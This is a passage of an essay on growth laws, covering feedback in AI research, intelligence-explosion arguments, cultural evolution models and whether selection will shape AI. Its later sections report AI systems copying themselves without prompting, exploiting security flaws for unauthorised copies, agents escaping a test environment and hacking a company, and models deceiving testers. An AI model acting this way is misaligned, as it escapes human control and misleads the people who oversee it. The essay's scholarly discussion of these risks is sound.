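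These figures give a rough value of φ for chips. An eighteenfold rise in effort between 1971 and 2014 is about 7% a year, while a doubling every two years is about 35% a year. Jones's formula then gives φ = 1 − 7/35, or 0.8. That is strong feedback, but it isn't enough. If chip companies had kept the research staff of 1971 and never added to it, the equation implies that chips would have become about 1,000 times denser by 2014. Doubling every two years makes them about 3 million times denser. (The estimate assumes that twice the researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If they partly duplicate each other's work, φ is higher.)

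So a record of exponential growth doesn't show that knowledge was driving its own growth at full strength. In the chip industry, companies made up the shortfall by hiring more people.

### When knowledge also produces researchers

Hiring can itself be part of the feedback. If more knowledge leads to more research effort, so that *S* grows in proportion to *A*^*k*, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\varphi + k}$$

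and growth accelerates whenever φ + *k* is above 1. With φ at 0.5 and *k* at 1, the total is 1.5, which is the runaway case in the table. Discoveries can become harder to make and still arrive faster and faster, because there are more and more people to make them.

The economist Michael Kremer used this idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) to explain why world population followed von Foerster's hyperbola for so long. In his model, the population grows until it uses up the extra food that better technology produces, and every extra person has some chance of making a discovery.

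Kremer also tested the model on regions that had developed separately. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If people are the source of ideas, the larger regions, with more people, should have advanced faster. By the time European ships reconnected the regions after 1500, the people of Flinders Island had died out. Among the rest, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania.

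This comes closer to what Popper asked for than any list of milestones, because the regions are separate instances and Kremer didn't choose their sizes. But there are only five regions, and the Old World also had more kinds of wheat-like grasses and large animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. The model also stopped working once population growth slowed, since more knowledge no longer led to more researchers.

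AI could restore that link. If better software makes AI systems more capable, and those systems do research on software, then knowledge again produces research effort. This could happen much faster than before, because a company can start another copy of a program in minutes, while a human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that they would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent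 than people.

Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to doubt it. First, good ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one in the 2000s. Second, bottlenecks limit progress. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole algorithm runs only ten times faster. Third, hardware faces physical limits, since transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Fourth, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and similar tasks.

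Thorstad argues that ideas would get harder to find even if AI supplied far more researchers, because the difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He is right, but this shows only that φ is below 1. Total research output can still accelerate if the results of research add enough new researchers. Falling research productivity therefore can't rule out an explosion without an estimate of *k*.

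The argument from chess depends on the scale used to measure skill. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, and a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, notes the same problem with measuring intelligence, although he too is a sceptic. Anyone who predicts or denies exponential growth in intelligence needs to say which scale they mean.

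The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback through software, chip design and chip production, each with its own time lag. If a shortage of computing power slows software progress, AI could help design and build more chips, which might relieve the shortage, but building factories takes years.

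Thorstad is most convincing against particular arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that the computing pioneer Alan Turing designed something vastly better than an average person could, without being vastly more intelligent. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

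Bostrom's argument uses an equation much like the economists'. The rate at which intelligence improves is the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If an AI's design effort is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth, with infinite intelligence after 18 months, by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He defends this by supposing that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But Bloom and colleagues found that effort rose eighteenfold. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising, which removes the historical support for Bostrom's curve.

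None of this shows that machines will stay near the human level. Thorstad considers intelligence that doubles every two years, and so grows a thousandfold in twenty, too slow for most versions of an intelligence explosion, but it would be very fast for everyone living through it. Walsh also rejects runaway growth, but in 2016 he expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

Walsh points out that a machine could improve itself forever without becoming much more intelligent. If each generation's gain is half the previous one, he says, intelligence never more than doubles. But the limit depends on the size of the first gain. If the first generation becomes ten times as intelligent, gains that halve each time still raise intelligence toward nineteen times its starting level.

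### An estimate of the feedback in AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI research has passed the threshold. Because "recursive self-improvement" has several meanings, the paper focuses on "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress would speed up even with no growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and chips.

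Their stock of knowledge is algorithmic efficiency. If new methods let a company train an equally capable system with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. Multiplying three quantities gives the strength of the loop, and acceleration requires a product above 1:

1. How much efficiency rises for a given rise in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have tripled every year, so the ratio is 1.
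2. How much AI capability rises with efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and get about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency.
3. How much research effort rises with each point of capability. They have almost no direct evidence for this.

The product exceeds 1 if a one-point gain on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

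For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold. Reaching it would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

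In the idea production function, a ratio of 1 in the first step means φ is about 0 for AI algorithms, if doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. The contribution from AI researchers, *k*, is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. The total is close to the top row of the table, where growth slows unless someone keeps adding researchers and chips. Companies are adding both very quickly, so progress could still accelerate for now.

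However, this answer depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from about threefold to tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure and all else equal, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain is only about 4% per point.

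An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to be strengthening. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until someone improves the other step. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. Such an agent could speed up progress for a while, then leave the harder problems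 to people.

Acceleration might also be limited to AI research. Programs that optimise other programs can check their own results quickly, whereas a new drug needs trials on patients. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, in tasks with quick and reliable checks, is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

The companies building AI have published figures on how much it helps them. All the figures in this table are self-reported.

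| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | From under 5% to 80% since before the preview of Claude Code |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers | From 50% for models of 2025 to 64% in April 2026 |
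| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running AI for internal coding | 100 times larger after six months |

The first figure appears in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Cunningham and colleagues collect the others. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote all the code themselves in 2021, began pasting in snippets from chatbots in 2023, and from 2025 had agents that could write and edit whole files.

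These figures are strong evidence that AI now takes part in its own development, but they don't measure *k*. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI may just write wordier code. OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows that the company finds AI worth paying for, but the increase began from an unknown and probably small share. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up.

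An outside test found more modest gains from AI. The Decoder reports that METR based the test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 improvements, contestants had made training 33 times faster, and each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people would have gained about 4% for that money. But the contestants had already found the easy improvements, so the results may be a poor guide to problems that fewer people have worked on.

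### An argument that needs no law of progress

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued for an intelligence explosion in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) without relying on any of these curves. They said they were not assuming that Moore's law would continue, that technological trends are exponential, or even that AI progress would speed up. They compared machine intelligence with eyes, which evolved many times by different routes. An outcome can be likely if many routes lead to it, even if nobody can predict which route will be taken or when.

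According to the argument, people will probably build AI with human-level abilities this century unless something halts scientific progress. Such an AI would have advantages over brains because it could run on more hardware, work faster, copy itself and edit its own program. It would also have a reason to use these advantages, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Machine intelligence would therefore probably far exceed the human level soon after reaching it.

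Copying matters most here, and it speeds up progress even when the feedback is weak. In the idea production function, multiplying *S* by 100 has the same effect as making time run 100 times faster, whatever φ is. If a company could replace its researchers with a hundred times as many equally good AI researchers, it would make as much progress in one year as the original researchers would have made in a century. With φ below 1, progress would then slow down, but from a far higher level. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly forecasts that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

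The weak point is the assumption that a hundred times as many researchers means a hundred times the research effort. Researchers also need chips for experiments, which they can't copy. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the century of progress takes at least ten years, which is still an enormous change.

The objection that technological progress has no established law doesn't refute this argument, because Muehlhauser and Salamon rely on mechanisms rather than laws. A critic has to dispute those mechanisms directly, for instance by showing that experiments will slow the AI researchers down. The objection does apply to anyone who treats as certain what Muehlhauser and Salamon say will "probably" happen.

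## How genetic evolution led to technology, and whether selection and drift act there

Mechanisms can also explain how technology began. Genetic evolution produced animals that learn from each other. Humans, one of those species, began to improve on what they learned, and their tools now change far faster than their genes. Researchers have modeled both steps and tested whether selection and drift also act on tools and ideas.

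### When copying pays

An animal can get a useful behaviour from its genes, work it out alone, or copy it from others, which biologists call social learning. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built much of the theory of cultural evolution, argued that the best method depends on how fast the environment changes. If conditions stay the same for thousands of generations, selection can build the right behaviour into the genes. If they change within a generation, the parents' knowledge is already out of date. Copying works best between these extremes, because it saves the animal the effort of finding things out. As *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* points out, few people have ever proved Pythagoras's theorem, but anyone who has learned it gets the same correct answer as someone who has proved it.

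In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that this saving may not benefit the population as a whole. Suppose knowing the right way to find food is worth 10 points. Individual learners lose 4 points working it out, so they always end up with 6. Copiers lose none, but they imitate a random member of the previous generation, and there is a 10% chance the environment has changed since then.

| Share of copiers | Copiers' average points | Population's average points |
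|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 75% | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 83% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 3.2 |

As copiers spread, they increasingly copy each other, and fewer individuals notice when the environment changes. Their advantage disappears when they make up about 83% of the population. Everyone then averages 6 points, the same as before copying evolved. The population would do better with equal numbers of each kind of learner, but copiers still have an advantage at that point, so selection keeps increasing their share.

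This result is called Rogers's paradox. According to *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, the stable mixtures in Rogers's simulations did no better than individual learners alone. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* adds age groups to the model, and the paradox remains. Copying raises the population's average only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Magnus Enquist and colleagues studied a strategy that does this, in which individuals copy first and learn on their own only if the copied behaviour fails. If everyone in the example used this strategy and lost no points by checking whether the behaviour worked, everyone would get 10 points in a generation when the environment had stayed the same and 6 when it had changed. With a 10% chance of change, the long-run average would be 9.6.

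In these models, copying spreads only under some conditions. If the environment had a 50% chance of changing each generation, even the first copier would average only 5 points, and copying would never get started. Copying also doesn't always lead to technology. Chimpanzees learn from each other how to crack nuts with stones, but they have not gone on to make nutcrackers.

### How copied skills build up

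Technology requires cumulative culture, which is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues compared this process to a ratchet, which turns forward without slipping back.

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled when the ratchet holds. Everyone in his model tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. With *N* learners, average skill changes each generation by

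$$\Delta\bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much the copies vary. The 0.577 comes from the skewed distribution Henrich assumed for the results of copying. If α is 9 and β is 1, average skill rises by about 2.2 points a generation among 40,000 people but falls by about 0.1 among 4,000. The break-even population is about 4,500, and it is higher for skills that are harder to copy.

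Henrich used the model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania, which came last among the surviving regions in Kremer's comparison. Perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and their tools were among the simplest ever recorded. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but had stopped doing both more than 3,000 years earlier. Henrich argued that the isolated island had too few learners to maintain the hardest skills.

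The anthropologist Dwight Read replied that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their environment. He argued that differences in hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on how risky it is to get food than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that Henrich's model links population to complexity only under implausible conditions, and that the archaeological evidence doesn't show the predicted link. The assumption that everyone can find and copy the best person is a strong one, since many people in small societies learn mainly from their parents.

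Laboratory experiments give Henrich some support. *Complexity and technological evolution* cites work by Maxime Derex and colleagues showing that group size affects whether people maintain a complex technology, but notes that these experiments don't concern how complexity increases. The question can't be settled from Tasmania alone, because it is one island with its own climate and food as well as a small population. But under both explanations, technology depends on local conditions and can go backwards.

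### What the stone tools show

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya and are about 3.3 million years old. Oldowan tools, the next type, appear from about 2.9 million years ago, according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. Their makers struck sharp flakes off a handheld stone.

People may never have lost the skill of making stone tools once they had it. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in the dates of Oldowan sites in Africa and found none long enough to suggest that the skill had been forgotten. But this doesn't prove that people taught it continuously, because the record would look the same if a clever individual could reinvent the method.

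In 2024 the archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault estimated when stone tools became too complicated for individuals to make without inherited knowledge. They counted the steps needed to make tools from sites spanning 3.3 million years, then compared the counts with what other primates and untrained people can produce. Until about 1.8 million years ago, tools took one to six steps, within the range individuals can manage on their own. Between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago they took four to seven. After that the number rose quickly, to as many as 18. Paige and Perreault concluded that cumulative culture probably began around 600,000 years ago.

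Other evidence points to roughly the same period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began fixing stone points to wooden shafts. Modern volunteers find this technique very hard to learn just by watching, partly because it requires an adhesive. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes handaxes from Jaljulia, Israel, from which toolmakers also struck carefully planned flakes, and interprets them as a sign of cumulative culture.

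The date is uncertain because nearly everything except stone has rotted away. People may have accumulated knowledge about plants, traps or wooden tools much earlier. The number of steps measures complexity, not usefulness, so a simpler method that worked better would count as a decline. *Complexity and technological evolution* found no dataset good enough to test the common belief that technology in general becomes more complex. Researchers had drawn family trees for arrowheads, cutlery, bicycles and canoes, but the trees contained no direct information about complexity.

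If Paige and Perreault are right, stone tools changed very slowly for about 2.7 million years before they began to improve quickly. Someone who studied only the first four-fifths of the record could not have extrapolated the rest. The later rise is what we would expect if a condition for accumulation, such as better teaching or larger groups, was met late.

### The Price equation in a workshop

Henrich derived his formula from the Price equation, which applies to anything that has descendants. In his model, the selection term is β ln *N* because learners choose the best teacher. The transmission term, −α + 0.577β, is the average loss in copying.

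A smaller example shows where deliberate improvement fits in. Suppose half the potters in a village get 60 good pots from every 100 they fire and train one apprentice each, while the other half get 80 and train three each. A potter's "fitness" is the number of apprentices they train, which averages 2. The covariance between fitness and good pots is 10, and dividing it by average fitness gives a gain from selection of 5 good pots per 100.

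If the apprentices copy imperfectly and each lose 4 pots, the average rises from 70 to 71. If they also try several kinds of clay and keep the best, and this gains them 6 pots each, the transmission term is +2 instead of −4, and the average rises to 77.

Guided change belongs to the same term of the equation as copying errors and mutation. In biology this term is usually small or negative for useful traits, since random changes rarely help, but in technology it can be large and positive. Even if every potter trained exactly one apprentice, so that there was no selection among potters, the average would rise to 72.

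When the apprentices compare clays, one can count the improvement as transmission among potters, or as selection among clays if each trial is treated as a separate individual and the clay they keep as the survivor. The equation balances either way, so it can't settle whether culture is really Darwinian. It also can't predict how good the apprentices' guesses will be, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

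The equation is harder to apply when an apprentice learns about clay from one potter and kilns from another. Each descendant then has several parents, and the researcher has to decide how much of the result to attribute to each.

### Drift in names and pots

Drift requires only copying and chance, so it should occur in culture wherever people don't care much which variant they copy. Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan tested this in 2004 with a model in which each person copies someone at random and occasionally invents something new. The model predicts that a few variants become very common while most stay rare. They found this pattern in American baby names, in the decoration of prehistoric German pottery and in how often later patents cite earlier ones.

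Archaeologists had already borrowed a test from genetics. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how Fraser Neiman compared the variety of decorations on southern Illinois pottery from 200 BC to AD 600 with the variety expected from random copying. A match suggests drift, and a clear difference suggests selection. Chance should also matter more when populations shrink, since a rare style can become the usual one if the few people left happen to use it. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* suggests that a fall in population between two farming cultures in Serbia may help explain why their pottery differed so much.

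But a pattern consistent with drift can have other causes. *You Name It* finds that Norwegian surnames, which parents don't normally choose, behave much as the drift model predicts, while first names such as Alf, Alfred and Arnold follow largely predictable curves with much less random variation. *Network analysis of the social and demographic influences on name choice* uses British records to suggest a reason. Some parents pick a name because it is rare, which makes it more common and so less attractive to the next parents. As Rebecca and Amy lost popularity, Rebekah and Aimee gained it. Like drift, this process can leave a few common names and many rare ones, so that distribution alone doesn't identify drift.

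The case for drift is strongest for things like pottery motifs, where every variant works equally well. It is weaker for patents, because an engineer who needs a battery doesn't choose a design at random. Even where drift occurs, it is no reason to expect technology to advance.

### Improvement without understanding

People can select better designs without knowing why they are better. In an experiment published in 2019, Derex and colleagues asked volunteers to position a movable weight on each of a wheel's four spokes so that the wheel rolled down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The volunteers worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. Everyone after the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had rolled with each.

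The wheels became faster along the chains, but the volunteers' understanding did not improve. Those at the end were no better than those at the start at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In a second version, volunteers could also pass on a written theory. The theories usually covered only one of the two physical effects that mattered, so successors paid less attention to the other, and the wheels were no faster than in the first version.

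This is good evidence that a technology can improve partly as organisms do, through variation and retention. However, the volunteers knew what they were trying to achieve, and each attempt took only moments. Tinkering is much less effective when each trial is very expensive or takes years.

Mokyr (2016) notes in *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* that people have used some techniques with almost no idea why they worked. They may also have had the knowledge needed for a technique without producing it, as with eyeglasses in ancient Greece and Rome.

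### Likenesses and differences

Ricard Solé and colleagues reviewed comparisons between biological and technological evolution in 2013. In both, new things descend from older ones with changes, old parts take on new uses, and separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Both also recombine what already exists, as when sex mixes the genes of two parents or a bicycle combines a chain drive with pneumatic tyres. In both cases, the combination may work only if all its parts are present.

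Andreas Wagner and William Rosen made a similar list in 2014 but added a difference. Living things build enormous variety from a few standard parts, such as the twenty common amino acids in proteins, which all join in the same way. Most technologies have no such set, so randomly swapping parts between a jet engine and a sewing machine would rarely produce a working machine. Wagner and Rosen saw digital circuits as a partial exception, because designers build them from a few kinds of standard element.

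Technology also differs from genetic evolution in that engineers have foresight. Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas an engineer can rule out most bad designs before building anything. Foresight makes large jumps possible and may also explain why technology changes faster, though engineers still discard many ideas.

Inventors also borrow freely across lineages. A car company can copy a rival's brakes within a few years, but a whale can't copy a shark's gills, even though bacteria exchange genes and even animals occasionally acquire them from other species. Solé and colleagues used the cornet to illustrate the problem this borrowing creates for historians. Makers copied features from each other's instruments, so the cornet's history looks more like a tangled network than a tree.

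The unit of heredity is also less clear in technology. Mokyr proposes the technique, a set of instructions for doing something. He distinguishes techniques from knowledge about how the world works, and argues that each affects the other. Someone who uses a technique may discover a fact about nature and then rewrite the instructions, whereas in the standard account of biology, an organism's experience doesn't rewrite its genes in this way. A technique can also fall out of use without being permanently lost. Hardly anyone tells the time with a water clock, but people still know how to make one, whereas biologists can't yet bring back a dinosaur.

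In Mokyr's account, people and organisations select techniques, and their criteria depend on history. Nineteenth-century American buyers put price and efficiency first, while French buyers often preferred individually made goods. Some countries chose nuclear power and others stayed with fossil fuels. A new technique can also change the conditions that made it succeed. Selection therefore acts on technology, but knowing this isn't enough to predict which techniques will succeed, and the same is true of organisms.

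### Whether natural selection will shape AI

The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy" over the world. Many later versions of this idea assumed that evolution always moves towards greater intelligence. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a better argument without this assumption.

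Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, some variants do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into new systems, so natural selection should act on them. He argues that selection tends to favour selfish traits, which in AI systems would be traits that expand their influence at people's expense. This definition of selfishness is broad. Under the version in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

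Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by keeping aggressive animals from breeding, while breeders of fighting dogs selected for aggression. The conditions don't specify who does the selecting, so meeting them doesn't imply selfishness. Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and companies still decide which AI systems to copy, change or abandon.

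Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. Darwin partly supports this view. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, argue that Darwin's comparison of breeding with natural selection was an inductive generalisation, not only a teaching aid. But Boudry and Friederich are right that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

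Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't make AI safe. An army could select AI systems for lethality, and they would still be fully domesticated. Competing companies might also produce a result that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, and argue that fierce competition doesn't necessarily favour dangerous traits. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since a plane crash is obvious to customers but a hidden flaw in an AI system may not be.

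The dispute grew in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems compete in open environments and that control erodes. They argue that in an ecosystem, even very simple replicators evolve cheating, parasitism and deception. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry agrees about the danger, noting that the replicators best at evading destruction are the ones that reproduce, and that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But he thinks the danger is much further off.

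Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can go wrong too, because developers judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour and can't test for every rare failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They write that this makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible, though it isn't evolution yet.

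Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders who knew nothing about genes also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years. He also argues that a language model can't be deceptive in the biological sense, because deceiving people once it is in use has no effect on its future copies. This is less convincing for models still in development. If a version scores well by misleading its testers, the company may keep it and build on it, so deception would help it leave descendants. Boudry and Friederich's better reply is that selfishness could build up gradually only if developers missed the problem over many generations.

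Elsewhere, Boudry calls computer viruses and worms a natural experiment, because they have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet. But in their joint paper, he and Friederich describe most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they don't mutate. They are therefore weak evidence about self-copying programs that do mutate.

A reader commenting on *What Does AI Want?* objected that a system of AI agents using OpenAI models had recently escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. That was a loss of control over the agents' actions. For natural selection to take over, copies of the agents would also have to survive outside the company's control, differ from each other and pass on their differences. The comment gives no evidence that they did.

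The two sides largely agree on what to prevent. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control, according to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. These could cover how many copies a system can make without approval and how much the copies differ.

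### Whether AI begins a major transition

Müller and colleagues also suggest that evolvable AI could begin a new major transition in evolution. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions in 1995. Their eight transitions included separate replicating molecules joining into chromosomes, simple cells giving rise to complex ones, and the origin of human language. In many of these, things that had once reproduced independently could now reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The ancestors of mitochondria, for example, were free-living bacteria, but mitochondria now reproduce only inside cells.

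Critics objected that the original list lacked a common principle. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), researchers have since adopted a narrower criterion, that a major transition creates a new population of evolutionary individuals. Naked mole-rat colonies count as a transition under this criterion. Human language fits it poorly because people who talk to each other still reproduce separately.

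The biologist Paul Rainey argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that people and AI could meet the narrower criterion only if children inherited the interactions between people and AI devices that affect survival and reproduction. A rule giving each child an AI system derived from the parents' systems could bring this about. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) develops the idea that selection could then act on humans and AI together.

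Today's language models don't meet this standard. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes them as systems that persist and change through retraining but do not reproduce independently. They may alter the conditions in which people evolve, as cities and farming did, but a person and an AI together have no offspring. This would change if AI lineages reproduced on their own and became tied to human partners, or if families handed AI systems down under a rule like the one above.

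Families seem unlikely to keep passing down AI systems, because human generations take decades and companies replace AI systems within a few years. A young adult would have little reason to keep a parent's old system when a better one was for sale. Rainey's suggestion about businesses avoids this problem. Companies compete and vary but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines and knowledge were in a portable AI system, its owners could copy that system into new companies, and the most easily copied companies might spread.

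Some researchers dispute that selection requires reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if its members only persist or disappear. If so, today's AI systems might already belong to an evolving population, though they wouldn't form a new individual with their users.

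A major transition in AI would not be the next step in a regular series. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight major evolutionary transitions in nearly four billion years, and each had different causes. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the transitions could easily not have happened and that there might never be another.

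A transition would also differ from the succession that Moravec predicted, in which machines replace people. Under the narrower criterion, replacement would not be a major transition, because people and machines would not have formed a new individual. In the merger that produced complex cells, both partners survived. One gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, even though they made the AI.

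## Proposed general laws that would cover both life and technology

Selection acts on organisms and, under some conditions, on tools, so several scientists have looked for a law that covers anything subject to selection. Some also propose a quantity that one could in principle measure in both a bacterium and a computer program. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns had no such quantity.

### Functional information

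Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* that none of the main laws of classical physics describes growing complexity. They think stars, minerals and living things all evolve in a similar way. Stars make more than 100 elements almost entirely from hydrogen and helium, and Earth now has over 5,900 known minerals, compared with about 20 in the oldest stardust. In each case, many parts can combine in a huge number of ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and some combinations last longer than others.

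The law they propose is that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. The formula is

$$I(E_x) = -\log_2 F(E_x)$$

*E*ₓ is how well a configuration performs function *x*, and *F* is the share of all possible configurations that perform it at least that well. Suppose a child makes a paper plane from a sheet with ten places to fold or leave flat. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible planes. If only one of them flies at least 20 metres, *F* is 1/1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If 32 of them fly at least 10 metres, *F* for that distance is 1/32 and the functional information is 5 bits.

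Wong and colleagues think the formula applies equally to molecules, languages, computer code and scientific knowledge. But an enzyme and a program with 10 bits each are equally rare among their alternatives, which doesn't make them equally advanced. The number of bits also depends on which alternatives one counts. If the sheet had an eleventh place to fold, and folding there always ruined the plane, there would be 2,048 possible planes and still only one that flew 20 metres. Its functional information would rise to 11 bits, though it flew no better.

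The law can fail as worded, even though it seems almost true by definition that keeping the planes that fly furthest should lead to planes that fly further. In Henrich's model of Tasmania, copying errors lower average skill in a small population despite strong selection for skill. Requiring selection to outweigh such losses would fix the law, but would reduce it to little more than the claim that function improves when gains exceed losses.

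Even with that condition, the law doesn't specify how fast functional information rises. It would rise whether someone folded paper planes at random or kept the good folds and changed one at a time. Folding at random would take about 1,024 tries to find the best plane, and each further bit would double that number. Keeping the good folds might lead to the best plane much sooner.

The increase the law predicts is also more limited than it seems, because it applies only to the function under selection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that other functions may decline, and that selection for fast copying can shrink a genome while functional information for the selected function rises. The top speed of airliners fell when Concorde retired, which fits the law if airlines were selecting for low cost, but we can't use the law to predict anything about aircraft until we know what airlines want.

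An earlier version of the idea has had some testing. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000) argues that natural selection in a fixed environment must increase the information a genome stores about that environment. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) reports experiments on digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that mutate and compete. It finds strong selection for information and concludes that information must increase as long as the environment stays fixed. It adds that past extinctions suggest information may not always have increased on Earth, where the environment changes.

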